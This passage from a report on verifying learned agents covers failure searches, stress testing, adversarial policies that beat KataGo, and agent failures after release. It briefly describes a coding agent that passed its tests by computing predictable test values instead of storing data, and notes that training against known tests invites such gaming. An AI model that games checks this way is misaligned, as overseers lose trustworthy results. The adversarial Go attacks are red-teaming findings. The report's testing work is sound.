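The experiment has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It used one problem, short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and programmers who mostly had less than a year's experience outside their courses. It also studied people who write programs, not people who test them. Supporters of voting among several programs criticised the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing many versions, and therefore of repeating such experiments.

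### Projects with and without independent verifiers

The NASA-funded study *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) compared whole projects by having two groups develop software from identical requirements. One group had an independent verification team, and the other did its own verification. The group with independent verifiers found errors a full development phase earlier and needed half the effort to remove them, according to *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000). Its system was also substantially more robust in a test of its operation, according to *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), a Virginia Tech report on what appears to be the same study.

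The study had only one group on each side, so a difference in the groups' skill could have produced the same results. Statistical tests on the individual faults cannot rule this out, because all the faults on one side came from the same people. The verifiers also added labour, so the study does not show what the other group could have achieved with more staff.

These verifiers shared their findings while the project was under way. Arthur and Nance credit them with spotting unclear statements in the requirements and design documents, and with constantly pressing the developers to correct problems. If the benefit was real, it came from separate people working alongside the project, so it is little evidence of whether a hidden plan helps.

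NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory added independent verification to two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared them with two similar earlier ones. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that the verification improved neither the development process nor the product. Comparisons with past projects are also weak evidence, since staff and tasks change. This study and the previous one leave open how much an independent team helps, even with ordinary software.

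### From programs to policies

Sion and April could count a fault as detected when a single test failed, because the specification defined what the program should do and the program's output was repeatable. A learned policy may have no such specification, and its behavior may vary between runs. The delivery vehicle could hit the obstacle in up to 10% of missions and still meet its requirement. A single crash would not show that it had missed the requirement, so testers of such an agent have to estimate how often it fails.

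Suppose that a seeded fault doubles a vehicle's collision rate near obstacles from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by comparison with a sound vehicle, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a team needs about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

trials of each vehicle. A long list of tests that each run once, which works well for a program, would probably miss the fault.

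Chance is also a source of false alarms that Sion and April's verifiers did not have. If a team checks a sound agent in 20 conditions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. A stricter threshold for each condition lowers that chance, but the team will then need more trials to detect real faults.

Missing requirements also make learned agents difficult to test. A verifier could derive a test directly from the rule that retrying a payment must not charge the customer twice, but nobody wrote a comparable rule against a delivery vehicle circling until its battery is empty. When a language model handles open-ended requests, testers often have to judge whether an outcome was acceptable, and reasonable testers may disagree.

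Some findings should carry over despite these differences. An agent's developers, like Sion and April's builder, can test only what they think of. Training is a search for a high score, so the lookup-table compiler is a close analogy for an agent trained against a known test. The size of the verifier's advantage is much less likely to carry over, because it varied from nothing to almost 16 percentage points even among three similar services.

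### An experiment on agents

Researchers could run the missing experiment in a simulator. They could train several hundred vehicles and plant one weakness in about half of them. They would have to plant it through training rather than by editing code, for example by preventing a vehicle from practising near obstacles or removing the penalty for collisions in one part of the floor. They would then need a very large number of trials to confirm that each weakness was present and that the other vehicles did not have it. These trials would serve the same purpose as Sion and April's reference program.

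Three kinds of team would test the vehicles, with equal time and equal numbers of trials: the original developers, new testers who could read the reward and training records, and new testers who had only the finished vehicle and its requirements. The researchers would record how many weaknesses each team found and how often it reported a weakness in a sound vehicle. Comparing the first two kinds of team would show the value of using new testers, and comparing the last two would show whether knowing how the vehicle was developed helps or hinders them.

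A second stage would measure the effect of hiding the testers' plan. Before retraining, half of the developers would receive the full plan, and half would receive only a description of the failures. The researchers would then test all the retrained vehicles in conditions that no team's plan included. The case for secrecy would be much stronger if the developers who saw the plan produced vehicles that did better on the planned tests but worse in the new conditions. If their vehicles did better in both, secrecy would be making vehicles less safe.

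If one kind of team finds 85% of weaknesses and another finds 95%, the experiment would need about 140 weakened vehicles per kind of team for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for human teams on most research budgets. Language models could write most of the test plans, as they did for Sion and April, and a smaller number of human teams could repeat part of the work to check whether people show the same pattern.

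## Experiments in searching for an agent's failures

Other experiments leave a trained agent unmodified and measure how quickly testers can make it fail. Most compare search methods rather than teams of people, so they are better evidence about what a verification plan should contain than about who should write it.

### From a hazard to a failure rate

For a warehouse robot, verifiers could build their plan in six steps:

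1. List the hazards in the operating domain, such as a collision that puts staff at risk when they retrieve the robot.
2. Choose conditions in which a hazard is likely or costly, such as a start beside a shelf.
3. Define failure as an event they can observe, such as touching the shelf, without using the reward.
4. Search those conditions for starts from which the robot fails.
5. Check that each failure is realistic. The start has to lie inside the operating domain, and a competent agent should be able to avoid the failure.
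6. Estimate how often the robot will fail in use, given how often each condition occurs there.

The reward can also mislead the search in step 4. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives two examples from standard simulated tasks. In Cart Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Every trial that lasts 500 steps earns a reward of 500, however close the pole came to falling, so a tester cannot use the reward to identify the trials that nearly failed. In Lunar Lander, an agent lands a spacecraft, and many safe landings earn low rewards, so a search for low rewards can waste trials on them.

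The reward is even harder to interpret with several agents. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for starting positions from which a group of cooperating agents earns a low total reward. The paper acknowledges that a low total does not show whether the agents' choices clashed or one agent acted badly.

### Why random trials miss rare failures

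If an agent fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent random trials contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the 3/n rule, a thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. By the same rule, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident to show that its car is worth deploying.

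Targeted trials need far fewer runs to expose a weakness. Suppose that 1% of starts are hazardous and that the agent fails in 10% of those and nowhere else. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%. A thousand random trials will include about ten hazardous starts, and the chance that they show no failure at all is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the verifiers instead run 250 trials from hazardous starts, they should see about 25 failures. The chance that they see none is less than one in 100 billion. But they have to know, or find out, which starts are hazardous.

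### From targeted trials to risk in use

A failure rate of 10% in hazardous starts would be alarming as a forecast for all use, and wrong. To get the overall rate, verifiers multiply the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of use, and add up the results:

$$P(\text{failure in use}) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of trials in use that fall under condition $i$, and $p_i$ is the failure rate under that condition. In the example, this gives $0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.001$.

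The same sum works for success rates. The delivery vehicle reached its destination in 60.8% of the verifiers' general trials and 57.6% of those that started near the obstacle. If a share $w$ of missions starts near the obstacle, success falls below the required 60% when

$$0.608\,(1 - w) + 0.576\,w < 0.60 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > 0.25$$

So a warehouse that loads more than a quarter of its vehicles beside obstacles would miss the requirement. This is only an illustration based on point estimates. Both rates are uncertain by several percentage points, so the real threshold could be much lower or higher, or might not exist. By a similarly rough calculation, the average time in unsafe zones would exceed 20 timesteps if more than about 56% of missions started near the obstacle.

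Often the conditions vary continuously and do not form a short list. Verifiers can then weight each trial separately, which statisticians call importance sampling:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

The start of trial $t$ is $x_t$, and $c_t$ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise. The weight is the probability of that start in use, $p_X(x_t)$, divided by the probability that the verifiers would choose it, $q(x_t)$. If they chose it 50 times as often as it occurs in use, a failure there counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

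Suppose the verifiers run 1,000 trials and give half of them hazardous starts. Each hazardous trial has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and each ordinary one a weight of $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. About 50 of the 500 hazardous trials fail, which gives an estimate of $50 \times 0.02/1000 = 0.1\%$, the correct rate. The typical error is about 13% of that rate. Random testing would need about 55,000 trials to be equally precise.

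That precision depends on ordinary starts being safe. A single failure among the 500 ordinary trials would triple the estimate, and seeing none shows only that the failure rate in ordinary starts is probably below 0.6%. If the agent can fail from a kind of start that the verifiers never choose, the formula leaves out those failures and the estimate is too low.

### Learning from an agent's training record

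Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drives a car around a new track in each trial and fails if it hits a wall. The other has to keep a humanoid body standing, starting from a different pose in each trial, and fails if the body falls.

The finished humanoid agents were hard to test because they seldom fell. After 300,000 training trials, the median agent failed about once in 110,000 trials. A program that had to learn where this agent fails would have almost no examples.

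Less-trained versions of the agent fail more often, and often for related reasons. The researchers had a training log that recorded each trial's start, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. They trained a neural network on this log to predict the probability of failure from a given start. To search for a failure, they drew a batch of random starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the agent failed.

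| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Trials to find a failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Trials to find a failure, learned predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Trials for a reliable estimate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Trials for a reliable estimate, learned predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The numbers of trials needed to find a failure are medians over five agents of each kind. The median reduction in trials was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours with random starts and 6 minutes with the predictor, which first took 70 minutes to train. An estimate counts as reliable here if it falls within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

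The savings were much smaller for estimating the failure rate, at 14-fold and 34-fold. A search can find a failure through a single weak spot, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs. Uesato and colleagues therefore chose starts for the estimates in proportion to the square root of the predicted failure probability. A start with 400 times the predicted failure probability of another is then only 20 times as likely to be chosen, so some trials still go to starts that look safe.

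They also compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the developers would have had no basis for choosing among them. The version selected using estimates based on the predictor was at least three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected on average.

The method relies on earlier versions failing in ways related to the finished agent's failures. If late training fixes the old weaknesses and creates a new one, the log will not help testers find it. A similar problem affected a simpler search, which reran the starts that had caused failures in training. It needed a median of 10,000 humanoid trials to find a failure, and it found none for one agent, which had learned to handle all of those starts.

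### Newer searches that use the record

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns from more of the training log than earlier predictors, which used only each trial's start and outcome. It also learns from what the agent observed and did at every step. Given a new start, it predicts the trial step by step, including the agent's actions, and scores how likely the trial is to end in failure. The simulator then runs the starts with the highest scores.

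Xu and colleagues tested agents that park a car, keep a humanoid upright and steer a small car from camera images. Each search method could propose 50 starts. DreamTest's best version found an average of 14.5 new failures on parking, 21.5 on the humanoid and 12.2 on driving. The best rival predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though DreamTest's lead on the humanoid could be due to chance. Random trials found fewer than one failure on parking and driving, and at most four on the humanoid.

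These counts are more trustworthy than those in earlier studies because Xu and colleagues corrected two errors. The first was treating failures in the training log as failures of the finished agent. When they reran 4,547 logged parking starts with the finished agent, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 recorded passes became failures. The second was counting failures already in the log as discoveries. On the driving task, one search that began from logged failures produced 36.8 failures in 50 trials, but 33 of them were copies of logged failures.

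The driving results also show that the failure rate in random trials depends on how the trials are drawn. The finished agent failed on 12.8% of the logged roads, so 50 such roads should have produced about six failures, but the random trials produced fewer than one. The program that generated the random roads probably made them easier than the logged ones. A team that reports a failure rate from random trials should therefore say how it drew them.

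DreamTest's imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the simulated car crashes. Such errors do little harm as long as dangerous starts still rank above safe ones, because the simulator checks every proposed failure.

### Searching without the record

Verifiers who follow AMLAS-RL may have to search for failures without the training log. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a testing tool of the same name, describes the usual method as running the agent, scoring what happens and using the score to choose further tests. Many such searches use the reward as the score.

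Lin and colleagues tried a simpler method. For each quantity that varies at the start, a tester names the value that should make the task hardest, such as the strongest initial push in Lunar Lander. A program then favours those values while spreading its trials as widely as it can. It doesn't use the training log or the results of earlier trials.

The researchers trained one agent for each of four tasks and kept only agents that failed in fewer than 0.5% of random trials. They then counted the trials each method needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 runs:

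| Task | Random trials | Hardest conditions first | Best reward-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 63 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 70 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 525 | 1,117 |

On Cart Pole, every reward-guided search did worse than random trials because all successes earn the same reward. A guided search can therefore do worse than random trials if its score contains no useful information.

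Reward guidance worked best in Mountain Car, where a car has to swing back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. The failures there lay among starts with low rewards. But the figure of 96 appears to leave out 2,000 preparatory trials the search needed. Mountain Car also shows that testers can misjudge where an agent will fail. Lin and colleagues expected the most failures from starts at the bottom of the valley, but the failures clustered some way to one side. Spreading the trials out still found them, though more slowly.

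The researchers also checked that the failures were avoidable. They confirmed that an agent could succeed from the hardest starts, and for the three simpler tasks they published other agents to show that every failing start had a solution. Without such a check, a search may report a lander crash that no agent could have prevented.

Agents trained with different algorithms for the same task had many failures in the same regions. A verification team without the developers' log might therefore learn where to look for failures by training its own agent. The evidence comes from Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, where the starting state consists of only two or four numbers. The humanoid's starting state has 47, and on that task the search method's advantage over two of its rivals could be due to chance.

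### Finding the most likely failure

A search that controls everything around an agent can almost always make it fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that an oncoming car can swerve into another car's lane too late for any driver to avoid a crash. A long list of such crashes reveals little about the agent, so Lee and colleagues search for the most likely failure instead of any failure.

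They applied this method to ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Engineers computed the system's advice from a mathematical model instead of training it by trial and error, but it presents the same difficulty as a learned agent because each instruction changes the situation that follows. The failure they searched for was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

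Among encounters that end this way, the search looks for the one with the highest total of

$$\sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

where $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$ is the probability of moving from one situation to the next. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. If one near collision requires two independent pilot delays, each with a probability of one in ten, it has a combined probability of one in 100. The search prefers it to a near collision that requires a sensor error with a probability of one in 10,000.

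The simulator's models of sensors, aircraft and pilots would be awkward to control one by one, so the search controls only the numbers that start the simulator's random number generators. It tries different numbers at each step, learns which choices lead towards likely near-collisions and spends more runs on those. It needs no knowledge of how ACAS X works inside.

Taking likelihood into account makes the failures a search finds more relevant, but only if the probabilities are right. If the model of pilot behavior understates how often pilots respond late, the search will rank encounters with late responses too low. Verifiers therefore have to check the model of the agent's surroundings as carefully as the agent.

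Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Developers of learned agents could use the same technique after retraining to look for conditions in which the new version fails but the old one succeeds.

The researchers belonged to the ACAS X validation team, which was separate from the developers. They received prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration and reported their findings to the developers. They did not set out to compare teams, so their work cannot show whether the developers would have found the same encounters with the same tool.

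### Adversaries for a Go program

Testers can also train a second agent to find the first one's weaknesses. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, and learned mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could make only legal moves. The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but did not use its internal numbers. Early in training, they also used earlier published versions of KataGo as easier opponents.

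Their first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that blocked such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new search against the patched program found a different weakness. The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how far the program looks ahead. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

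These failures are realistic. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Against the adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, although the adversary loses to human amateurs. People had played and analysed games with KataGo since 2019, which amounted to a very large general test, yet the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness.

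The second adversary was less effective against programs it had not trained against. Without further training, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong programs. A verification team should therefore search for failures in the exact version it will assess, though a person who understands a failure in one agent may be able to reproduce it in others.

### New adversaries for hardened programs

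KataGo's developers began adding positions from the ring attack to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that looked only a little way ahead. Anyone who had kept the old adversary as a fixed test would have concluded that the developers had repaired the weakness.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo. One won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, using a new trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Another used a larger ring to win 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

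The researchers then tried a stronger defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained a KataGo program to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved program. The final program reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained without any of the intermediate programs, won 81% at 512 visits. It used less than 5% as much computation as the program it beat. It won less often when the program looked further ahead, so the defence made attacks harder without removing the weakness.

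Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program with a different type of neural network, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that self-play training is responsible for the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions.

These results support writing new tests after developers have trained against the old ones. They apply less directly to a verification team that reports only a short list of failures, because the defenders in the experiments could practise against a whole adversary or many of its positions. Practice against known attacks did make the program safer against those attacks and somewhat harder to beat in general, so the experiments do not show that the developers should have seen less of them.

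### When a search finds nothing

A search can show that an agent fails but cannot prove that the agent never fails. Lee and colleagues contrast searches with mathematical proofs, which can rule out failures but are difficult to apply to large systems.

Even targeted random trials say little about the rest of the operating domain. Suppose that verifiers see no failure in 1,000 trials from ordinary starts or in 250 from hazardous ones, and that hazardous starts make up 1% of use. The 3/n rule bounds the two failure rates at 0.3% and 1.2%, so the overall rate is at most about

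$$0.99 \times 0.3\% + 0.01 \times 1.2\% \approx 0.31\%$$

Both bounds hold simultaneously with at least 90% confidence. The 250 targeted trials barely affect the total, which comes almost entirely from the ordinary starts. Verifiers therefore need general trials to bound the overall rate, and targeted trials to find failures they can describe and repair.

The 3/n rule also requires random draws within each condition. A search that chooses each start based on earlier results does not meet this requirement, so 5,000 such trials without a failure give no equally simple bound on the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random trials alongside a guided estimate, and relying on the random trials if they reveal several failures. This at most doubles the number of trials.

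### Simulators and the real world

The tests of driving, walking and aircraft encounters all took place in simulators, which can produce failures that would not happen in reality and miss others that would. A simulated humanoid may fall because the simulator models friction incorrectly, and a real one may slip on a surface that the simulator lacks. Imrie and colleagues did not measure this gap between simulation and reality in their example. Go has no such gap because a computer can reproduce the game exactly.

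Verifiers could measure part of the gap by repeating some trials on the real machine. Suppose a simulated robot fails from 20 starts, but the physical robot fails from none of them. By the 3/n rule, the physical robot probably fails from fewer than 15% of such starts, so the simulator overestimates the danger. Verifiers would also have to repeat some starts from which the simulated robot succeeds, in order to find failures that the simulator misses.

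### Search method, access and separate teams

These experiments are mostly evidence for the search methods rather than for using a second team. Uesato et al. and Lin et al. trained the agents they tested, so developers could get similar gains on their own. Outsiders found KataGo's weaknesses, but its developers could have trained the same adversaries if they had thought of it. None of these studies gave developers and verifiers the same search tool and compared what they found.

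The evidence on access is stronger. Uesato and colleagues used the training log to greatly reduce the testing needed, and the more detailed records that DreamTest uses improved its predictions on parking and driving. Lin and colleagues achieved a much smaller reduction on a humanoid without a log, but their agent failed about a hundred times as often, which made its failures easier to find by random testing. Comparing the two reductions therefore does not show how much a log helps. Access to internals seems less important, since the Go adversaries needed only the network's outputs.

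These results support giving verifiers the training log, which developers can share without seeing the verification plan. But the log covers only the conditions the agent was trained in. If the developers never started a robot beside a shelf, a predictor trained on their log has no examples of what happens there. Uesato and colleagues partly allowed for this in the humanoid tests, where their predictor gave higher failure probabilities to starting conditions unlike those in the log. Verifiers can also choose some test conditions based only on the hazards, before they open the log.

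## Learned agents after release

After release, users put an agent into situations that no test team planned, and often run it far more times than any test team could. Records of that use can show whether the earlier tests predicted the agent's behaviour. A single failure seldom settles the question, because most test results are consistent with some failures.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 random trials without failing. By the 3/n rule its failure rate could still be about 0.3%, so 30 failures in 10,000 uses would not contradict the test. If it fails 200 times instead, its failure rate in use is about 2%. The chance that an agent with that rate gets through 1,000 trials without a failure is

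$$0.98^{1000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$$

Luck cannot explain such a result, so either the trials differed from the conditions of use or the testers did not recognise failures when they saw them.

### A query that ran and returned the wrong number

The software consultancy Thoughtworks had the second problem. Its paper *An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability* describes a healthcare platform where insurance analysts could ask questions in ordinary language and an agent would query a database and return a figure. A clinical reviewer asked for readmission rates (how often patients return to hospital) since January 2024 among people with congestive heart failure, counting only members of Medicare Advantage, the part of the US public insurance scheme that private companies run.

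The agent made three mistakes in producing its figure. It included people in Original Medicare, which the government runs. It used an outdated list of diagnosis codes that lacked some for heart failure, and it started the period a year too early. Thoughtworks had evaluated the system from request to answer but caught none of these mistakes, because the query ran properly and the figure was believable.

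A targeted test could have exposed these mistakes if its author had known the right answer in advance. For example, a tester could invent a small database and work out the readmission rate by hand:

| Invented hospital stays for heart failure | Stays | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 onwards, older codes | 100 | 20 |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 onwards, newer codes | 100 | 40 |
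| Original Medicare, 2024 onwards, older codes | 100 | 15 |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023, older codes | 100 | 12 |

The correct answer, from the top two rows, is 60 out of 200, or 30%. An agent that made all three mistakes would use every row except the second and answer 47 out of 300, or about 16%. Both figures look reasonable to anyone who does not know the answer. Each mistake on its own would give a different wrong answer (25%, 20% or 24%), so the tester could tell which one the agent had made.

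The developers could have written the test themselves, and it would work whether or not they could see it, but they needed somebody who knew that heart failure had new codes. Thoughtworks traced the errors to two layers of the system, which different teams owned. The layer that defines clinical terms for the agent held the outdated definitions and could not separate the two kinds of Medicare. If a verification team had taken its list of codes from that layer, its reference answer would also have left out the second row, and the team would have marked the agent's mistake as correct.

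Thoughtworks tells this story to promote its own method and does not name the client, so outsiders cannot check it. The mechanism is still plausible, and the consultancy admits a failure of its own tests.

### The survey of 157 organisations

In June 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people at 157 organisations, each with at least 100 employees. It asked whether, in the past 12 months, their organisation had deployed an AI agent or other language-model feature that passed internal evaluations and then caused a failure in front of customers. Half said yes, and a quarter said it had happened more than once (*The agent evaluation gap*, 2026).

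"Failure" covered an incorrect output, a broken workflow or a quality incident, so one wrong answer to one customer could count the same as a day-long breakdown. The question also covered features that only produce text and take no sequence of actions, which are not learned agents as this report uses the term.

The respondents were self-selected, and 38% of them had the final say on buying AI products. VentureBeat calls the result directional rather than precise. In a random sample of this size, the margin of error for a result near 50% would be about 8 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that people with a bad experience were more willing to respond.

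Besides the half who said yes, 36% reported no such failure, 8% ran no evaluations before release and 6% did not track causes closely enough to know. These add up to 100%, so the half is a share of all respondents, although VentureBeat at one point describes it as a share of those that run evaluations. Among organisations that did run them, about 54% said yes.

A later wave of the survey, in August, had 140 respondents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) puts that share at 61% among those that run evaluations before release. The rise from 54% could easily be due to chance, even if both samples had been random.

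Neither figure is a failure rate for agents, because an organisation that releases many products has many opportunities to fail. If each product has a 1% chance of failing a customer, an organisation that releases 70 of them has about an even chance of at least one failure:

$$1 - 0.99^{70} \approx 0.51$$

If an organisation releases three products and internal tests have a 20% chance of being wrong about each, the chance of at least one error is about 49%. The survey results are consistent with both a market in which internal tests are wrong 1% of the time and one in which they are wrong 20% of the time.

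Some organisations that reported no failure may have had one without noticing. In June, 51% monitored only whether their agents were functioning, for example whether requests completed and how fast, while 23% automatically checked whether the answers were right. The first kind of monitoring would not have flagged the heart-failure query, because it ran without an error.

### No comparison with a separate team

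A failure in use can show that earlier testing missed something, but not that a separate team would have caught it. VentureBeat asked about all internal evaluations, whoever wrote them. To learn whether separate verification helps, researchers would need to know how many verified and unverified agents organisations released, and how many of each failed.

Failure rates after release could make independent verification look ineffective even when it works. Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independence where a failure would matter more, so companies that follow their AMLAS guidance will send their riskiest agents to separate verifiers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 simple agents tested only by their developers fail in use, as do 10 of 100 difficult agents that a second team also verified. The verified agents fail more than three times as often, but if 20 of them would have failed without the second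 team, verification halved their failures.

Successes are also harder to find in public records than failures. When verifiers stop a bad agent before release, no customer is harmed and people outside the company may never hear of it. An agent that passes verification and works for years produces no incident to report. AMLAS-RL requires a verification log, and collecting these logs from many companies would at least show how many agents verifiers had rejected. That count could overstate the benefit of verification, because some of those agents might have been harmless in use and the developers might have caught others with another week of testing.

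### Conditions that the tests left out

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a distinction from the computer scientist Ion Stoica and his colleagues that helps sort such failures. A requirement gap occurs when people leave something they want out of the written requirements. A model gap occurs when the system meets conditions in use that its testers did not assume ("model" here means a picture of the surroundings, not a neural network).

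In Stoica's example, a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The database passed its tests, but it had stopped storing data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the new program calculated each one on request. Nobody had written down that the database must store whatever users give it, which is a requirement gap. The test values were also more regular than those of real users, which is a model gap. A test with random values that the program could not predict would have exposed the fault, whether or not the agent could see the test.

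A verification team that works from the developers' written requirements has the same requirement gaps as the developers. It can still narrow a model gap by collecting its own information about where the agent will work.

The conditions where a system is used can change after a sound test. Hawkins and colleagues mention systems that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. The predictions are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. If a crowded hospital starts to admit only the sickest patients, predictions that were accurate in spring may be wrong by winter, even though the software hasn't changed.

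People are part of the setting too. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to take account of human oversight when they decide how safe a learned component must be on its own. Suppose that a coding agent makes a harmful change 5% of the time and a reviewer catches 80% of those. The share that reaches customers is

$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.80) = 0.01$$

or 1%. If the company later drops the review, the share rises to 5% with the same agent and the same test results.

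Of the 140 respondents in August, 27% worked for organisations that already let some low-risk agents put changes into live systems without human validation, and another 20% worked for organisations preparing to do so within a year. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. Plumb treats this as a real shift within the surveyed organisations. But reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Companies rarely change tools that fast, so the July and August samples may have included different kinds of organisations.

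Developers can monitor the assumptions behind their tests. Thoughtworks proposes writing each one down as a "truth contract", which specifies what must hold, how to measure it, how much deviation is tolerable, who is responsible and what happens if it fails. The team then reruns the relevant tests when the system or a definition changes, or when a failure occurs in use. For the delivery vehicle, a contract could cover the share of missions that start beside an obstacle. By a rough estimate from the two teams' results, the vehicle would miss its 60% requirement if that share rose above a quarter. Moving the warehouse's loading bay next to the shelves could raise the share above a quarter within a day, and the team could detect the change by counting starting positions before breakdowns revealed it.

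### The erroneous behaviour log

In the last stage of AMLAS-RL, engineers install the agent in the larger system and test it in realistic scenarios. For the delivery vehicle, these would include the tasks before and after the drive, because the goods have to arrive undamaged. They also start an erroneous behaviour log, which records the model's output whenever somebody detects a failure.

A log entry for a photograph classifier can be one photograph and the wrong label. Imrie and colleagues point out that an agent's log has to hold sequences of states, and that engineers may need methods of analysis that look further back in time. The vehicle receives 48 sensor readings and issues two wheel commands at each timestep, so a complete mission of 250 timesteps comes to

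$$250 \times (48 + 2) = 12{,}500$$

numbers, which costs almost nothing to store. A complete log of a language model's session is a more delicate matter, since it may contain the user's private files.

Imrie and colleagues suggest that the developers use the log to find the situation and action immediately before a crash or an entry into an unsafe zone. The developers might then add a shield, software that replaces the agent's action with one known to be safe. This works well if the last action was the mistake. But if the vehicle entered a narrow gap 20 timesteps earlier, every remaining action may be bad. When a vehicle circles until its battery is empty, as may have happened in many of the developers' trials, no single action caused the failure, and engineers have to see the whole path to recognise the circling.

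A shield also changes the agent's behaviour, so both teams need to test the shielded vehicle. A vehicle that stops whenever it comes close to the obstacle would crash less often, but it might then stay there indefinitely.

The log should also cover a random sample of missions, including successful ones, so that engineers can compare failures with ordinary missions. Suppose 30 of the 40 collisions in the log happened in missions that began beside a shelf. If three-quarters of all missions begin there, those starts are no more dangerous than the rest, but engineers can't tell this from the collisions alone. The sample might also reveal failures that nobody had detected, such as a vehicle that spills a little of its load because it reverses all the way.

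### Returning findings to both teams

A failure in use can require a project to return to any earlier stage of AMLAS. In Imrie and colleagues' example, the log goes back to the stage where developers train the agent. The verifiers should also receive the log, because an unexpected failure may reveal a condition their plan omitted or an outcome they measured badly. In the healthcare case, the developers needed to update the codes. A verifier could have concluded more generally that checking whether an answer is plausible does not replace comparing it with a known answer.

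*Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026) recommends turning every incident that occurs in use into a permanent regression test, which developers repeat after each change to check that the old fault has not returned. This is especially good practice for learned agents, because retraining can undo an earlier repair.

The article also cites the AI company Anthropic's distinction between an agent that succeeds at least once in several attempts and one that succeeds every time. Regression tests for an agent whose results vary must account for this difference. If a fault appears in one attempt out of 20, a single rerun will pass 95% of the time even if the developers have fixed nothing. They would need 59 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate had fallen below one in 20.

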